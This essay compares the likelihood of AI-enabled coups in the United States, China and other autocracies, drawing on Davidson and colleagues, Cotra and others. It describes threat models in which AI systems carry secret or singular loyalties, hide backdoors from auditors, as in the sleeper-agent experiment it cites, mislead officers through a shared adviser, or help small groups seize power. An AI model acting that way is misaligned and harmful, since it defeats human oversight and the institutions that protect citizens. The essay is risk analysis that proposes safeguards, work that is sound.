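# Is an AI-enabled coup more likely in the United States, China or elsewhere?

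## What an AI-enabled coup is and what it would take

An AI-enabled coup is an illegitimate seizure of state power by one person or a small group, made possible or much easier by advanced artificial intelligence. Humans plan it and hold power afterwards, unlike in the older worry that AI systems might seize power for themselves. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published that April by the Oxford research group Forethought, argues that one could happen even in an established democracy. The paper does not rank countries, and a ranking is hard to make because the United States has most of the leading AI companies, China combines strong AI with one-party rule, and several other states have armies with a record of seizing power.

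Coups come in two main kinds. In a military coup, officers order troops to seize key buildings and declare themselves in charge. In an executive coup, or self-coup, a leader who already holds office takes powers that the law denies them. An executive coup rarely has a clear date and tends to come at the end of democratic backsliding, the step-by-step removal of checks on an elected government. Loyalists fill the courts and the legislature, critical newspapers lose state contracts or face lawsuits, and at some point observers agree that the old legal order has gone. Venezuela, a fairly healthy democracy for decades, went through this entire process. Entrenchment is a separate category, in which a sitting ruler makes their own removal much harder and nobody new takes power.

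### Why a coup needs people

In the podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (AXRP, 2025), Davidson bases his account of how coups work on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*. Soldiers do not want a bloodbath against their own side, so in a crisis each tries to work out who will win and joins that side. Before the coup, a soldier may hate the government and still obey it because he expects everyone else to. The plotters have to make him expect everyone to obey them instead. They capture the radio station, announce that the senior generals are with them, occupy a few important buildings, and rely on the lack of open opposition to persuade everyone else. Sometimes the ringleader only has to gather the top commanders, tell them that they have all already agreed, and wait to see whether anyone objects.

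A coup can succeed with very few soldiers. Davidson and colleagues cite the 60 troops who deposed the president of Dahomey, now Benin, in 1967, and the ten soldiers who carried out Ghana's coup of 1981. But a coup depends on many more people than those who start it, because thousands have to stand aside and somebody has to run the country afterwards. Davidson mentions another case in Ghana in which discontent was so widespread that the military rulers eventually handed power back.

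Dictators depend on other people too. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson for 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, observed that even Vladimir Putin cannot collect the taxes himself or hold all the guns. The people who do these jobs can refuse, stall, leak information or go on strike, and a ruler who loses the support of enough of them falls. Davidson and colleagues think advanced AI could end this dependence, and most of their argument follows from that claim.

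### The AI that the argument assumes

They assume AI that outperforms the top human experts in the fields that matter for taking power, including weapons development, strategic planning, public administration, persuasion and cyber offence. They also assume that AI can do physical work, up to controlling robots that fully replace human soldiers. They do not claim that the AI systems of 2025 could enable a coup.

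The argument depends on the number of AI systems as much as on their skill. Davidson and colleagues start from an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the largest AI company could command about 10²³ computing operations a second by 2030. Estimates for the human brain run from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. If AI systems matched people operation for operation, the company could run the equivalent of between 1 million and 10 billion workers. The range is wide and the result depends mostly on that assumption, but even the low end is about the size of a large army. A system that thought ten times as fast as a person and worked 24 hours a day instead of eight would also do thirty days of human thinking in one. Davidson told 80,000 Hours that a company leader who secretly diverted 1% of the computing power could have the equivalent of a million smart, hard-working people plotting.

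### Three ways to need fewer people

An AI system with singular loyalty openly obeys one leader above the law or the institution it serves. It would replace the soldiers and officials whose consent a plotter now needs. In a mature democracy, troops would mostly refuse a president's order to clear parliament, but robots that put the commander-in-chief's orders first would carry it out.

For this to work, the machines must already be in service, and they must replace people entirely. In another interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson stresses that a leader still needs soldiers and civil servants while AI only assists them, but needs nobody once AI can do the whole job. He calls this change a "phase shift".

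Davidson and colleagues describe how an army might come to field such machines. In a tense stand-off with a rival power, officials rush robots into service and train them to obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first. Requiring obedience to the head of state sounds reasonable because the office has legitimate authority, and it is hard to specify what a machine should do when a president and a court disagree about what is legal. But in their account, militaries are unlikely to field systems trained for coups, so a plotter would have to guess how ordinary military AI would behave in one. The plotter would still face the old problem of finding out who will join, and a wrong guess could be fatal. In the AXRP interview, however, Davidson suggested that 10% of the machines might be enough if the other 90% tended to do nothing in a constitutional crisis.

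An AI system has a secret loyalty if it covertly serves someone other than the people it appears to serve. Such systems could replace the human conspirators in an ordinary plot, whom the leader must recruit one at a time and any of whom may talk. Davidson and colleagues think the most likely beneficiary is an executive of a leading AI company, who commands no troops but can influence how the company builds its systems. Before such a coup could happen, AI must be doing most of the work of developing new AI, so that few employees are in a position to notice the secret loyalty. Auditors must also fail to find it, and the government or the armed forces must then adopt the systems widely.

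The evidence so far supports only a weak version of this claim. Researchers at Anthropic trained a model to write secure code when given the year 2023 and to insert flaws when given 2024. Davidson, who cites this experiment, said in April 2025 that such techniques were still crude and that thorough testing would probably expose them. In a separate experiment, which Davidson and colleagues also cite, auditors with access to the training data found the hidden objective that developers had planted in a model, but a team that could only question the model did not. Detecting hidden objectives therefore depends a good deal on how much access companies give auditors.

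Exclusive access means that a few people can use AI much more capable than anyone else's. This AI would replace the strategists, propagandists, engineers and weapons designers whom a power-seeker would otherwise have to hire and keep quiet, while opponents would have nothing comparable. The plotter needs an AI project far ahead of the rest, and a position inside or over it that allows unsupervised use of its best systems. The armed forces need not have automated anything.

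Davidson and colleagues offer several reasons to expect such a lead. The cost of developing a frontier model, one of the most capable at a given time, was growing about 2.5-fold a year when they wrote, which drives out smaller competitors. A government might merge the leading projects for national security. The first company to automate AI research could also pull away from the others. Davidson estimates a 40% chance that the first four months after automation would bring three years' worth of progress at recent rates. A rival four months behind would then be as far back as GPT-2 was from ChatGPT.

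Davidson and colleagues also give contrary evidence, mostly in a footnote. The computing power needed to reach any fixed level of performance was falling about threefold a year, which lets followers catch up. In one dataset of the most expensive models, four groups appear between 2000 and 2020 and more than twenty after that. Davidson and colleagues think these trends are weaker than those favouring exclusive access. That judgement depends heavily on the forecast about automated research, and if the speed-up is mild, the case for exclusive access is much weaker.

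### Two families of paths

The first family of coups uses military AI. A leader may exploit a flawed command structure that gives one person control of too many machines. Secret loyalties in the systems may give control to someone outside the chain of command. An attacker with a large lead in cyber offence may hack the systems, disabling some and taking over others. These three routes require armed forces that have already deployed autonomous weapons in large numbers, but a fraction of the forces can be enough if the rest do not intervene. In a fourth route, which does not depend on earlier deployment, a small group with exclusive access could design and manufacture its own weapons quickly and in secret. This route is the most speculative of the four because it requires automated factories as well as automated research.

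In the second family, AI helps people carry out conventional coups and backsliding. Some of the effect is indirect. Job losses, polarisation and international tension caused by AI could bring the kind of upheaval researchers have linked to both. Davidson and colleagues also draw on research into oil states, where governments funded by resource revenue instead of their citizens' taxes tend to become less accountable. The same might happen to a government funded by taxes on AI companies.

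Other effects favour a leader who already holds office. Governments have many legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff. With cheap AI labour, a leader could use these powers in full, and selectively, against opponents. The leader could also replace employees who now stall or blow the whistle. Davidson and colleagues worry most about such replacements at bodies that check the executive, such as electoral commissions.

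AI could assist a coup by human troops just as directly, without any robots. In Singh's theory, a coup's outcome depends on what soldiers believe other soldiers will do. Davidson and colleagues imagine an army in which most officers consult the same AI adviser. Whoever controlled that adviser could tell them all at once that the coup had already succeeded.

### What this implies about countries

Davidson and colleagues say their account of the risk applies to any political system. Backsliding by definition starts from a democracy, but they note that an autocrat could use the same techniques to strengthen their hold on power. Their analysis of safeguards is specific to democracies, though they think many of the principles apply elsewhere. An AI-enabled coup could still be far more likely in some states than in others, depending on who has the AI, who commands the machines and who could stop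 them.

They do single out the state at the frontier of AI development, which they identify as the United States and possibly China in future. Very rapid progress might give that state a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to defeat or dominate every rival. Whoever seized it could go on to control much of the world, for instance by blocking other countries' AI programmes or building weapons that upset the nuclear balance. 80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* is more cautious about this step. No single institution, not even the most powerful government, makes all the important decisions today, so taking over one state may be a long way from ruling the rest.

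### Four meanings of "more likely where?"

The question in the title can mean at least four things, and they need not have the same answer.

One approach is to count the coups in which AI plays a part, but the count depends on the threshold. If it includes officers who use a commercial chatbot to draft their proclamation, nearly every coup will soon qualify, and the list will match the places where coups already happen. Counting only coups that AI makes possible or much easier gives a shorter list.

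Another is the rise in risk that AI causes. Suppose AI raises the chance of a coup over some period from 20% to 22% in one hypothetical country and from 0.1% to 2% in another. The first country is still far more likely to have a coup, but the second country's risk has risen by nearly as many percentage points and is twenty times what it was. Davidson worries that democracies are like the second country. They have almost no coups now, largely because their soldiers would refuse to take part, and automation removes the need for soldiers.

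Entrenchment needs its own measure because it can reduce the number of coups. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) describes two dangers, that autocracies become more stable and that democracies turn authoritarian. Only the second involves anyone seizing new power. In *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Stead and Hobbs explain how autocracies could become more stable. Rulers have always relied on a coalition of generals, intelligence chiefs and senior officials, who are also in a position to remove them. If loyal AI systems did the coalition's work, the ruler would no longer need it. A country might then look safe when measured by its number of coups, because nobody could mount one any longer.

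The remaining measure is expected harm to the world, which is the chance of a coup multiplied by the damage it would do. If Davidson and colleagues are right about the leading AI power, even a small chance of a coup there could mean more expected harm than a large chance in a state with little power beyond its borders.

### What "near-term" covers, and what is still missing

"Near-term" is best read as the years to about 2035. Davidson and colleagues wrote in 2025 that many researchers and industry leaders thought AI could plausibly surpass human experts within five or ten years. They acknowledged broad disagreement. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median dates for this ranged from 2047 to 2116, depending on how it was defined.

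As of December 2026, some of these conditions are closer to being met than others. AI writes most of the code at the leading companies and does a growing share of their research, but it has not replaced the researchers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all compete at the frontier, so no project has an obvious runaway lead, although each company uses new models internally before releasing them and outsiders cannot easily judge the gap. Robot armies are furthest off. No state has enough robots to replace its soldiers, and *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) still treats replacing human operators as a future decision for military leaders. An elected leader could still begin democratic backsliding without robots, by expanding surveillance or installing more compliant officials.

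## The United States: a president, the armed forces and the AI companies

In the United States, the president has lawful command of the armed forces and directs the federal agencies, while a handful of company leaders control the frontier AI models. A coup could start from either side, or the two could work together.

### A president who installs loyal machines

A president could seek control of the government's AI systems openly. Davidson and colleagues imagine a popular president who announces that AI will take over work throughout the executive branch and demands that the systems put presidential directives first, with only minimal checks on legality. Officials resign and the press objects, but the president persists, and the courts, under pressure, allow it. Such a demand would be even easier to justify in the armed forces, where the president is commander-in-chief. Davidson pointed out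 on the AXRP podcast that no military drone has ever checked whether an order was legal, so a president could present obedient machines as normal practice.

Davidson expects that such a president would use as little force as possible, to keep up an appearance of legitimacy. In his scenario, the president starts to ignore the courts and Congress, and drones force protesters to go home. Officials who refuse to cooperate lose their jobs or go to jail. Opponents with equally good AI could use it for advice, but they could not load their own software onto the government's robots or give that software an agency's legal powers.

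It is unclear whether a robot army of this kind would be illegal. Davidson thinks the Constitution clearly aims to limit the president's control of the military, but its framers did not foresee robots, and he is not confident that the text rules out such an army. Daniel Filan, who interviewed him, added that American judges tend to follow a law's text rather than its presumed intention, which could make this gap more dangerous.

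For now, the main obstacle to a coup by a president is that it would need soldiers' cooperation. American soldiers strongly oppose breaking the law and expect their colleagues to oppose it too. Davidson notes that Donald Trump ran into friction with the military when he wanted its help against protests. A brilliant AI adviser would not remove this obstacle. Davidson thinks a president with exclusive access to one would mostly use it to plan how to get loyal systems installed, and he doubts that access alone would be enough. A president would therefore need military automation, which has barely begun, and would have to get the machines through procurement, where many officials and engineers could see whose orders they followed.

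### A company leader with the best AI

A company's leader has exclusive access to each new model by default, because the company can use it before anyone else. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra (2026) explains that this access might become power over a state because governments will increasingly need AI to defend themselves against AI, just as police need cars to catch criminals in cars. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have stayed within a few months of each other for about two years. If automated research made one company's lead vast, no one could defend against its systems without using them.

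The army and the police would then depend on one supplier. If that company had trained its AI to obey its chief executive, the government would in effect be relying on double agents. The company could instead sell nothing and use its best systems to develop weapons that threaten the US military. Cotra says all this depends heavily on how fast AI progress accelerates.

Secret loyalties are harder to carry out than this might suggest. Davidson told AXRP that the evidence would last even if the techniques for hiding them improve. A company might pass every test, but someone could examine a stored copy of the model with better methods five years later. A general-purpose model would also probably not control the drones directly. It would have to help design hundreds of specialised military systems and hide a way to control them all. Contractors and security staff, who are already on guard against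 Chinese infiltration, would review those designs.

Davidson knew of no ordinary arms maker that had staged a coup with its own weapons. Soldiers operate the weapons and several companies supply them, which makes it hard for any one company to stage a coup. Autonomous weapons could remove the first obstacle, and the dominance of a single AI company could remove the second.

The 2026 post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* concludes that a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos makes some coups more plausible, because a smaller group could disrupt important digital systems at a critical moment. Mythos found thousands of previously unknown flaws in widely used software, and Anthropic restricted access to it. Through Project Glasswing, the company gave selected companies early access so that they could repair their software. The post welcomes the project but objects that one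 private company was deciding who could defend themselves, and it identifies control over access as the nearer-term risk.

That is a weak form of exclusive access. Google, one of Anthropic's main competitors, was among the partners, and plotters who shut down a network would still have to get soldiers and officials to obey them.

### The two together

A president and the head of an AI company could each supply what the other lacks. The company could train systems to obey the president, who could order agencies to adopt them and keep regulators away. With the president involved, they would not have to hide this loyalty from the government's leadership.

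The company might not be a willing partner. Davidson told AXRP that nothing explicitly prevents the executive from demanding AI without guardrails, and that companies might be in a weak position to refuse. A reader commenting on Cotra's essay thinks partial or full nationalisation is much more likely than a company overpowering the state, and that this would give the executive branch great influence over what frontier models are trained to value.

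Such an alliance could also turn against the president. Davidson illustrates this with a story set in 2030, in which the government merges frontier AI development into one project. The project's director replaces the researchers with AI loyal to him, secretly builds the same loyalty into military systems, and eventually has robots surround the White House.

Competition between AI companies is the best protection against a coup in the United States. Davidson suggests that two independent companies could check each other's models for secret loyalties. One company's system might control a military robot while the other's could shut it down, so a plot would need both companies. He thinks a carefully designed national project could be safer than the current arrangement, which he considers very poor, but he would prefer several regulated projects.

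### How Davidson ranks the dangers

When AXRP asked Davidson to compare the likelihood of different coups, he gave only a partial ranking. He had already said that mature democracies resist military coups well but have recently looked less secure against executive coups. He put autocracies such as China and Russia at "very large risk" of an executive coup in the long run, because their rulers have already completed at least half the process. He did not say whether a president or a company leader was more likely to stage a coup. The company has the AI but must hide what it does, whereas the president can act openly.

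He put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, a figure he called "very made up", and did not give a date. He thought some of the steps were fairly likely, such as very few companies developing superintelligent AI and their leaders wanting more influence. He thought others were less likely than not, such as a leader taking a truly egregious step and the plan then working. He gave the example of two steps at 40% each, which together have a 16% chance. For the total to be 10%, the remaining steps would need a combined probability of about 60%. He then wondered whether the figure should be higher, because either a president or a company could carry out a coup.

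Through 2035, an AI-enabled coup by a president looks more likely than one by the leader of an AI company. A president can begin with existing powers of dismissal and appointment and existing procurement rules, while a company leader needs either a decisive technical lead or AI systems whose loyalty to that leader nobody can detect.

### Why the risk might be highest here, and why it might not

The United States is arguably the most likely place for an AI-enabled coup because it leads in AI, so dangerous capabilities will probably appear there first. Plotters could come from its government or its AI companies, while most states have no company at the frontier. An elected president also has much more power to gain than a ruler who already has nearly all of it. Davidson has written that someone who wanted to rule the world might do best to start with a coup in the United States, or whichever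 country leads in AI.

This last argument is mostly about the stakes. Davidson doubts that a democratic United States would use its lead to dominate other countries, partly because its companies would compete to sell AI abroad. A dictator could force them all to charge extortionate prices. That makes an American coup worse for the world and may attract an unusually ambitious plotter, but it does not make the coup easier. A president also has more power still to gain because so many institutions stand in the way, and those same institutions make a coup harder.

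Automation would weaken all of these institutions' ability to stop a coup. It would affect soldiers most, because a fully automated force has nobody who can refuse orders. Courts would keep their legal authority, but they rely on officials to carry out their rulings, and AI loyal to the coup's leaders could replace those officials. Congress controls the money, so it has a lot of influence before a robot army exists and would have much less afterwards.

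The states have their own police forces and run the elections, with thousands of local officials counting the votes. Automating the federal government would not change that directly, although state police could do little against a federal robot army. Rival AI companies remain a check only while they are roughly equal and independent, and a sudden acceleration in AI research or a forced merger could quickly end that. Several of these protections ultimately depend on soldiers who will not fire on judges, legislators or voters, and would be much weaker without such soldiers.

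### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 is the clearest test so far of what happens when an AI company refuses a government. Anthropic's contracts prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and for mass surveillance of Americans. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) recounts the dispute from the court's opinion. In January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into the Pentagon's AI contracts. On February 24 he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused.

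The administration did much more than end a contract. On February 27 Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. Hegseth declared that no military contractor could do any business with the company, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. The Pentagon then formally labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and the company sued in two courts.

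The courts disagreed. In August a federal judge in California, Rita Lin, ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism, as Huamani (2026) reported. On September 25 a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

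Both rulings stand because the Pentagon used two different laws. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (Morse, 2026) argued on November 20 that the full court would probably agree to do so, because it had reversed rulings favourable to the executive in three major cases since 2018.

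The dispute matters for coup risk mainly because the same restriction can look like a protection or a threat. A company that refuses to let its AI be used to watch citizens limits what a president can do. But the Pentagon sees a supplier that can limit a military system as a danger, which is a serious concern for anyone worried about a company-led coup. Neither side's position addresses both the risk of a coup by a president and the risk of one by a company.

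The dispute also shows that a president can make refusal very expensive. Anthropic estimated that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. When the appeals court declined to suspend the designation in April, it gave great weight to the Pentagon's judgement during an active military conflict. A president who wanted to rush machines loyal to him or her into service would probably do so during a similar emergency.

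None of this suggests that the government was planning a coup. It demanded freedom to use AI for any lawful purpose, which is very different from demanding AI that obeys the president over the law. But the difference would shrink if the executive branch could decide for itself what was lawful.

### The September accord and the use of AI in government

Four days after the appeals ruling, Trump signed an agreement at the White House with the leaders of the main American AI companies, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports that the companies promised internal controls, an independent outside auditor and a board committee to evaluate the auditors' reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The text leaves open whether these steps will become law.

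Outside audits could make secret loyalties harder to hide if the auditors looked for them and had access to the training data. But Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, objects that no public authority receives the audit reports or can punish a company. This weakens the defence against a coup by a company leader, and the accord does not limit what a president may ask of the companies. The companies' willingness to sign the accord is poor evidence of a joint plot, since its safety measures are voluntary and several companies were already taking them in some form.

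Government use of AI is broad but still far from what a coup would need. In December 2025 the Pentagon opened a chatbot platform, GenAI.mil, to its roughly three million military and civilian personnel. By September 2026 Trump had also launched a new government AI tool, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic showed how quickly it can come to depend on a company's AI. It banned other contractors from using Claude but required Anthropic to keep providing it for up to six months, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. Yet these tools mostly assist people rather than replace them, and those people can refuse an order.

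Expert ratings of American democracy give more cause for concern about a president than about a company. Political scientists surveyed by the Bright Line Watch project gave it an average rating of 67 out of 100 after the November 2024 election and 55 in February 2025. Davidson told AXRP later that year that many commentators saw serious backsliding in the United States. These are judgements about the health of institutions, and nobody can convert a 12-point fall into a probability of a coup. AI also had little to do with the decline. But if the experts are right, a president who acquired loyal AI would face fewer obstacles to a coup.

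### Safeguards, and whether a president could remove them

Davidson and colleagues recommend that companies train their models to refuse to help with coups, let independent groups test whether the models refuse, and audit them for secret loyalties. They say security should be strong enough to stop even senior executives from tampering with a model. They want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person can direct enough of it to stage a coup. They also want Congress to have its own technical experts, so that oversight does not depend on the executive branch.

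Cotra proposes requiring AI companies to sell any model they use internally, which would limit exclusive access, and to train their models to obey the law instead of the company. An outside body would have to verify that they do both. However, selling a model as good at hacking as Mythos would also give attackers access to it.

The constitution that Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 lists helping anyone seize extreme and illegitimate power among the few things Claude must never do. It compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and says Claude should refuse such requests even from Anthropic. The late-2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent document, the Model Spec, was less direct. It ruled out using OpenAI's models for persecution, mass surveillance or eroding participation in civic life.

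Training does not guarantee that a model will follow these rules, especially if someone splits a plot into harmless-looking tasks. Anthropic's constitution also covers only its general-access models, and the company trains some specialised models differently. The systems that matter most in a coup might be military ones, and the public rules may not apply to them.

Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power. But they argue that some, such as technically enforced terms of service, would survive because no leader can remove them alone. They also think safeguards may prevent a clear opportunity for a coup from arising, so that a leader never seriously considers one.

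In its dispute with Anthropic, the government could not make the company drop its restrictions, but it could stop buying from Anthropic and look for a supplier that accepted its terms. One company's refusal therefore protects the country only if the other suppliers also refuse or Congress writes the same restrictions into law. A determined president would find it much harder to overcome a statute, several independent suppliers and human soldiers than one company's contract.

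A statute requiring military AI to obey the law would still have to cover disputes between a president and the courts. Davidson suggested on the AXRP podcast that the AI might then act on its best prediction of how the Supreme Court would rule if its justices were acting in good faith. He added the good-faith condition in case the justices had joined the coup.

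## China and other autocracies: coups against the ruler and entrenchment by the ruler

In an autocracy, generals, party rivals or technologists could use AI to remove the ruler in a coup. The ruler could also use AI to become almost impossible to remove, which is entrenchment. The executive coups that Davidson fears in China and Russia would mostly be entrenchment, because the same rulers would stay in power.

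The line between a coup and entrenchment is less clear in a one-party state whose leader still shares some power. If the leader used AI to strip his colleagues of their remaining power, he would still be in charge, but his colleagues could fairly call it a coup.

### Loyal subordinates or competent ones

A dictator's most capable subordinates are also the most dangerous, because a general who can win a war can also organise a coup. Dictators have therefore often promoted people who are loyal but mediocre. This is a form of coup-proofing, the term for steps rulers take to stop their own soldiers and officials from overthrowing them. Promoting such people makes the ruler safer, but the state makes poor decisions and handles crises badly, a problem political scientists call the loyalty–competence trade-off.

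The political scientist Seva Gunitsky and the security technologist Bruce Schneier think AI could ease this trade-off by letting rulers monitor subordinates more closely or replace them (*The AI Autocrat*, 2026).

Monitoring software might detect changes in an official's spending or pattern of meetings, so the ruler would not have to rely on informants, who have interests of their own. It could help expose a coup because plotters have to contact each other to find out who would join, and those contacts leave traces. A ruler who trusted the software could also risk appointing better generals. If it then missed a plot, the plotters would be much more capable than the generals he used to promote.

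AI has begun to replace the people who serve autocrats, starting with easy jobs. Margarita Simonyan, who runs the Russian network RT, has said that some of its presenters are AI-generated. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (Gunitsky, 2026) quotes her explanation that they need no salary and "won't get arrested". They also won't protest on air, as Marina Ovsyannikova, an editor at Russia's Channel One, had done in March 2022 when she ran onto the set of the evening news with an anti-war sign.

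Soldiers and police officers are much harder to replace than presenters. Lian (2026) points out in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem* that surveillance still depends on people for enforcement, and that those people can shirk, disobey or defect. Until robots can do that work, monitoring will affect a ruler's safety more than replacement will.

### Zero Trust and what came after it

The best-known test of monitoring is China's Zero Trust system, which compared records from more than 150 government databases to detect embezzlement and nepotism by officials. Chen reported in *Is China's corruption-busting AI system 'Zero Trust' being turned off* that it had helped catch 8,721 officials, although only 30 counties and cities used it. Officials resisted, and local governments began to roll it back in 2019. Gunitsky suspects that officials would not tolerate the system because it worked too well.

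This looks like good evidence that bureaucrats can defeat a system designed to watch them, because they hold the data and run the offices where the software has to work. But Zero Trust was a local experiment, and the monitoring of Chinese officials continued after it was scaled back.

By March 2025, discipline inspectors in the northern city of Suihua were using the DeepSeek language model to check old-age subsidies, and had found payments to three dead people. The RSIS commentary *AI-Powered Anti-Corruption Drive* (Kam, 2025) also describes a case in which DeepSeek took 72 hours to trace bribes through 20 shell companies, which would have taken investigators three months. In Zhejiang province, inspectors detained an administrator of state assets after AI flagged possible misconduct in public tenders, according to NDTV. *AI, big data to be deployed to fight graft* (Yang, 2026) reports that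 the Communist Party's top discipline body made digital supervision a priority again in January 2026. This time the demand came from the top of the Party, so local officials will find it harder to resist.

All these cases are about corruption, and none shows software uncovering a plot against Xi Jinping. Corruption files are still politically useful because, if many officials have something to hide, a leader with evidence against most of them can choose whom to punish. Nagawa (2026), in *Will AI Surveillance End Bureaucratic Autonomy?*, argues that civil servants can resist abuses of power because politicians cannot see everything they think and do. AI lets politicians see more by combining records that were once kept in separate systems.

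### Finding a plotter among loyal officers

Coup plotters are harder to find than corrupt officials because they are much rarer. *The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) calls the resulting problem the autocrat's calibration dilemma. Any system that predicts disloyalty needs a threshold for labeling someone a risk. Lowering the threshold catches more real opponents but also flags more innocent people, who may turn against the regime.

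Suppose a ruler monitors 100,000 officers and ten of them are plotting. A system that catches 90% of plotters and wrongly flags 1% of everyone else would flag nine plotters and about 1,000 loyal officers. Arresting them all would damage the army and give the remaining officers a reason to plot.

Anastasopoulos and Lian add that people adapt. Citizens wear masks, use coded language and move to private chats, while local officials manipulate the figures Beijing uses to judge them. They call the result in China "threshold whiplash", in which the authorities tighten control and then abruptly loosen it. Their example is the zero-covid policy, which local officials enforced rigidly for nearly three years. Protesters held up blank sheets of paper in November 2022, and Beijing announced a sweeping relaxation on December 7.

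The example shows that Beijing can misjudge how much control people will accept. But Xi survived the reversal, so it is weak evidence that such mistakes endanger the ruler. Better AI would also make the dilemma less severe. Instead of arresting everyone the system flags, a ruler could transfer some of the thousand officers and have AI investigate all of them more closely, which would be far too much work for a human security service to do discreetly.

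Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argue in an essay quoted by MediaPost that AI can undermine autocracies by reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies. For example, a ruler who is sure that one faction is disloyal might build that suspicion into the system and miss a plot by another faction.

### The Party's control of the army

The Chinese army belongs to the Communist Party rather than to the state. Xi chairs the Central Military Commission, which commands the army, and political commissars share authority with commanders throughout the ranks. A general who wanted to move troops against Xi would have to win over or get past both the commanders and the commissars.

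Xi has also removed many of the people best placed to attempt a coup. Two former defence ministers, Li Shangfu and Wei Fenghe, were purged before the Party suspended Miao Hua, who oversaw political work in the armed forces. In October 2025 the Party expelled Miao and He Weidong, one of the commission's two vice-chairmen. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of the other vice-chairman, Zhang Youxia, and of Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. That left only Xi and Zhang Shengmin of the seven men appointed to the commission in 2022. Zhang Shengmin made his career in discipline inspection, and ORCA (2026) treats his promotion to vice-chairman as a sign of the discipline inspectors' growing power.

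Outsiders do not know whether any of these men plotted anything, and there is no public evidence that AI played a part in their removal. Xi was able to dismiss his most senior commanders without provoking a visible revolt, and the purge suggests that he did not trust men he had promoted himself. Zhang Youxia was one of the few senior officers with combat experience, so in removing him Xi gave up competence for his own safety, broadly in line with the trade-off.

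A leader in this position has an obvious reason to want machines that are loyal only to him. He would also face fewer legal objections than an American president, since the Chinese army's first duty is already to the Party. It would be harder to decide whether the machines should obey the Party's leadership as a group or Xi personally. If they obeyed only Xi, his colleagues would lose their last practical means of removing him.

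Commanders could also anticipate this, and a general who expects to lose all influence once the machines arrive has a reason to attempt a coup before then. He would still have to find allies among officers who have just watched several of their superiors disappear.

### Dependence on a few engineers

Gunitsky and Schneier doubt that automation would free a dictator from unreliable people. Somebody has to build, maintain and retrain the systems, and the ruler cannot judge that work. He would depend on a small group of engineers instead of a large bureaucracy. Gunitsky and Schneier call these engineers "digital praetorians", after the Roman guards who protected emperors and later sold the throne.

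These engineers could help a coup without fighting anyone, because they decide which threats the system flags and what information reaches the ruler. They could make a deal with the challenger, delay alerts by a few hours and switch off a recognition system at the right moment. When Yevgeny Prigozhin's mercenaries advanced on Moscow in 2023, Vladimir Putin relied on his security services to tell him what was happening. Gunitsky expects future rulers to rely on intercepts, camera feeds and regional reports that software has already filtered.

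The mechanism is plausible, but there is little evidence for it. Gunitsky points to Russia, where IT specialists began to flee after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The Kremlin offered tech workers deferments from conscription, exempted their firms from taxes and subsidised their mortgages. When it ordered a mobilisation that September, it exempted IT workers. This shows that the Kremlin found them hard to replace, but not that they had any influence over who ruled Russia. Most of them worked on ordinary business software.

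Engineers also have no troops. They could cut off a ruler's information, but someone else would have to arrest him, so they are more dangerous as accomplices than as leaders. A ruler can set engineers against each other, as dictators have long done with rival security forces. He could have separate teams run separate AI systems and compare the results.

The argument would change if AI could maintain itself. Gunitsky assumes it cannot for the foreseeable future, though he mentions a prominent AI researcher who was convinced it soon would. If the researcher is right, a ruler in the early 2030s might need very few engineers, because the systems could repair, retrain and check themselves. Nobody could then threaten to walk out or quietly degrade a camera feed.

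The ruler's dependence on engineers would then be temporary, but it would be greatest just before it ended. Someone would have to decide whom the self-maintaining system obeys, train it to obey that person and test whether it does. A ruler who could not check this work would have to trust the people doing it completely. If they secretly made the system loyal to someone else, it could stay that way after he dismissed them. Self-maintaining AI therefore helps a ruler only if he gets through this handover safely. After that, the engineers would be no threat, and he would depend on the AI and a supply of chips.

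### China's companies, models and chips

Private companies such as DeepSeek and Baidu build China's frontier models, so the people who understand the systems best work outside the Party and the army. Chinese executives therefore have some of the access that could make American company leaders dangerous, but their government supervises them much more closely. Since March 2022, regulators have required big platforms to register algorithms that could sway public opinion or mobilise people. As Anastasopoulos and Lian note, a major update can trigger a security review. Registration would probably not reveal a loyalty that was well hidden in a model, but the state would soon notice an executive who tried to build an independent power base.

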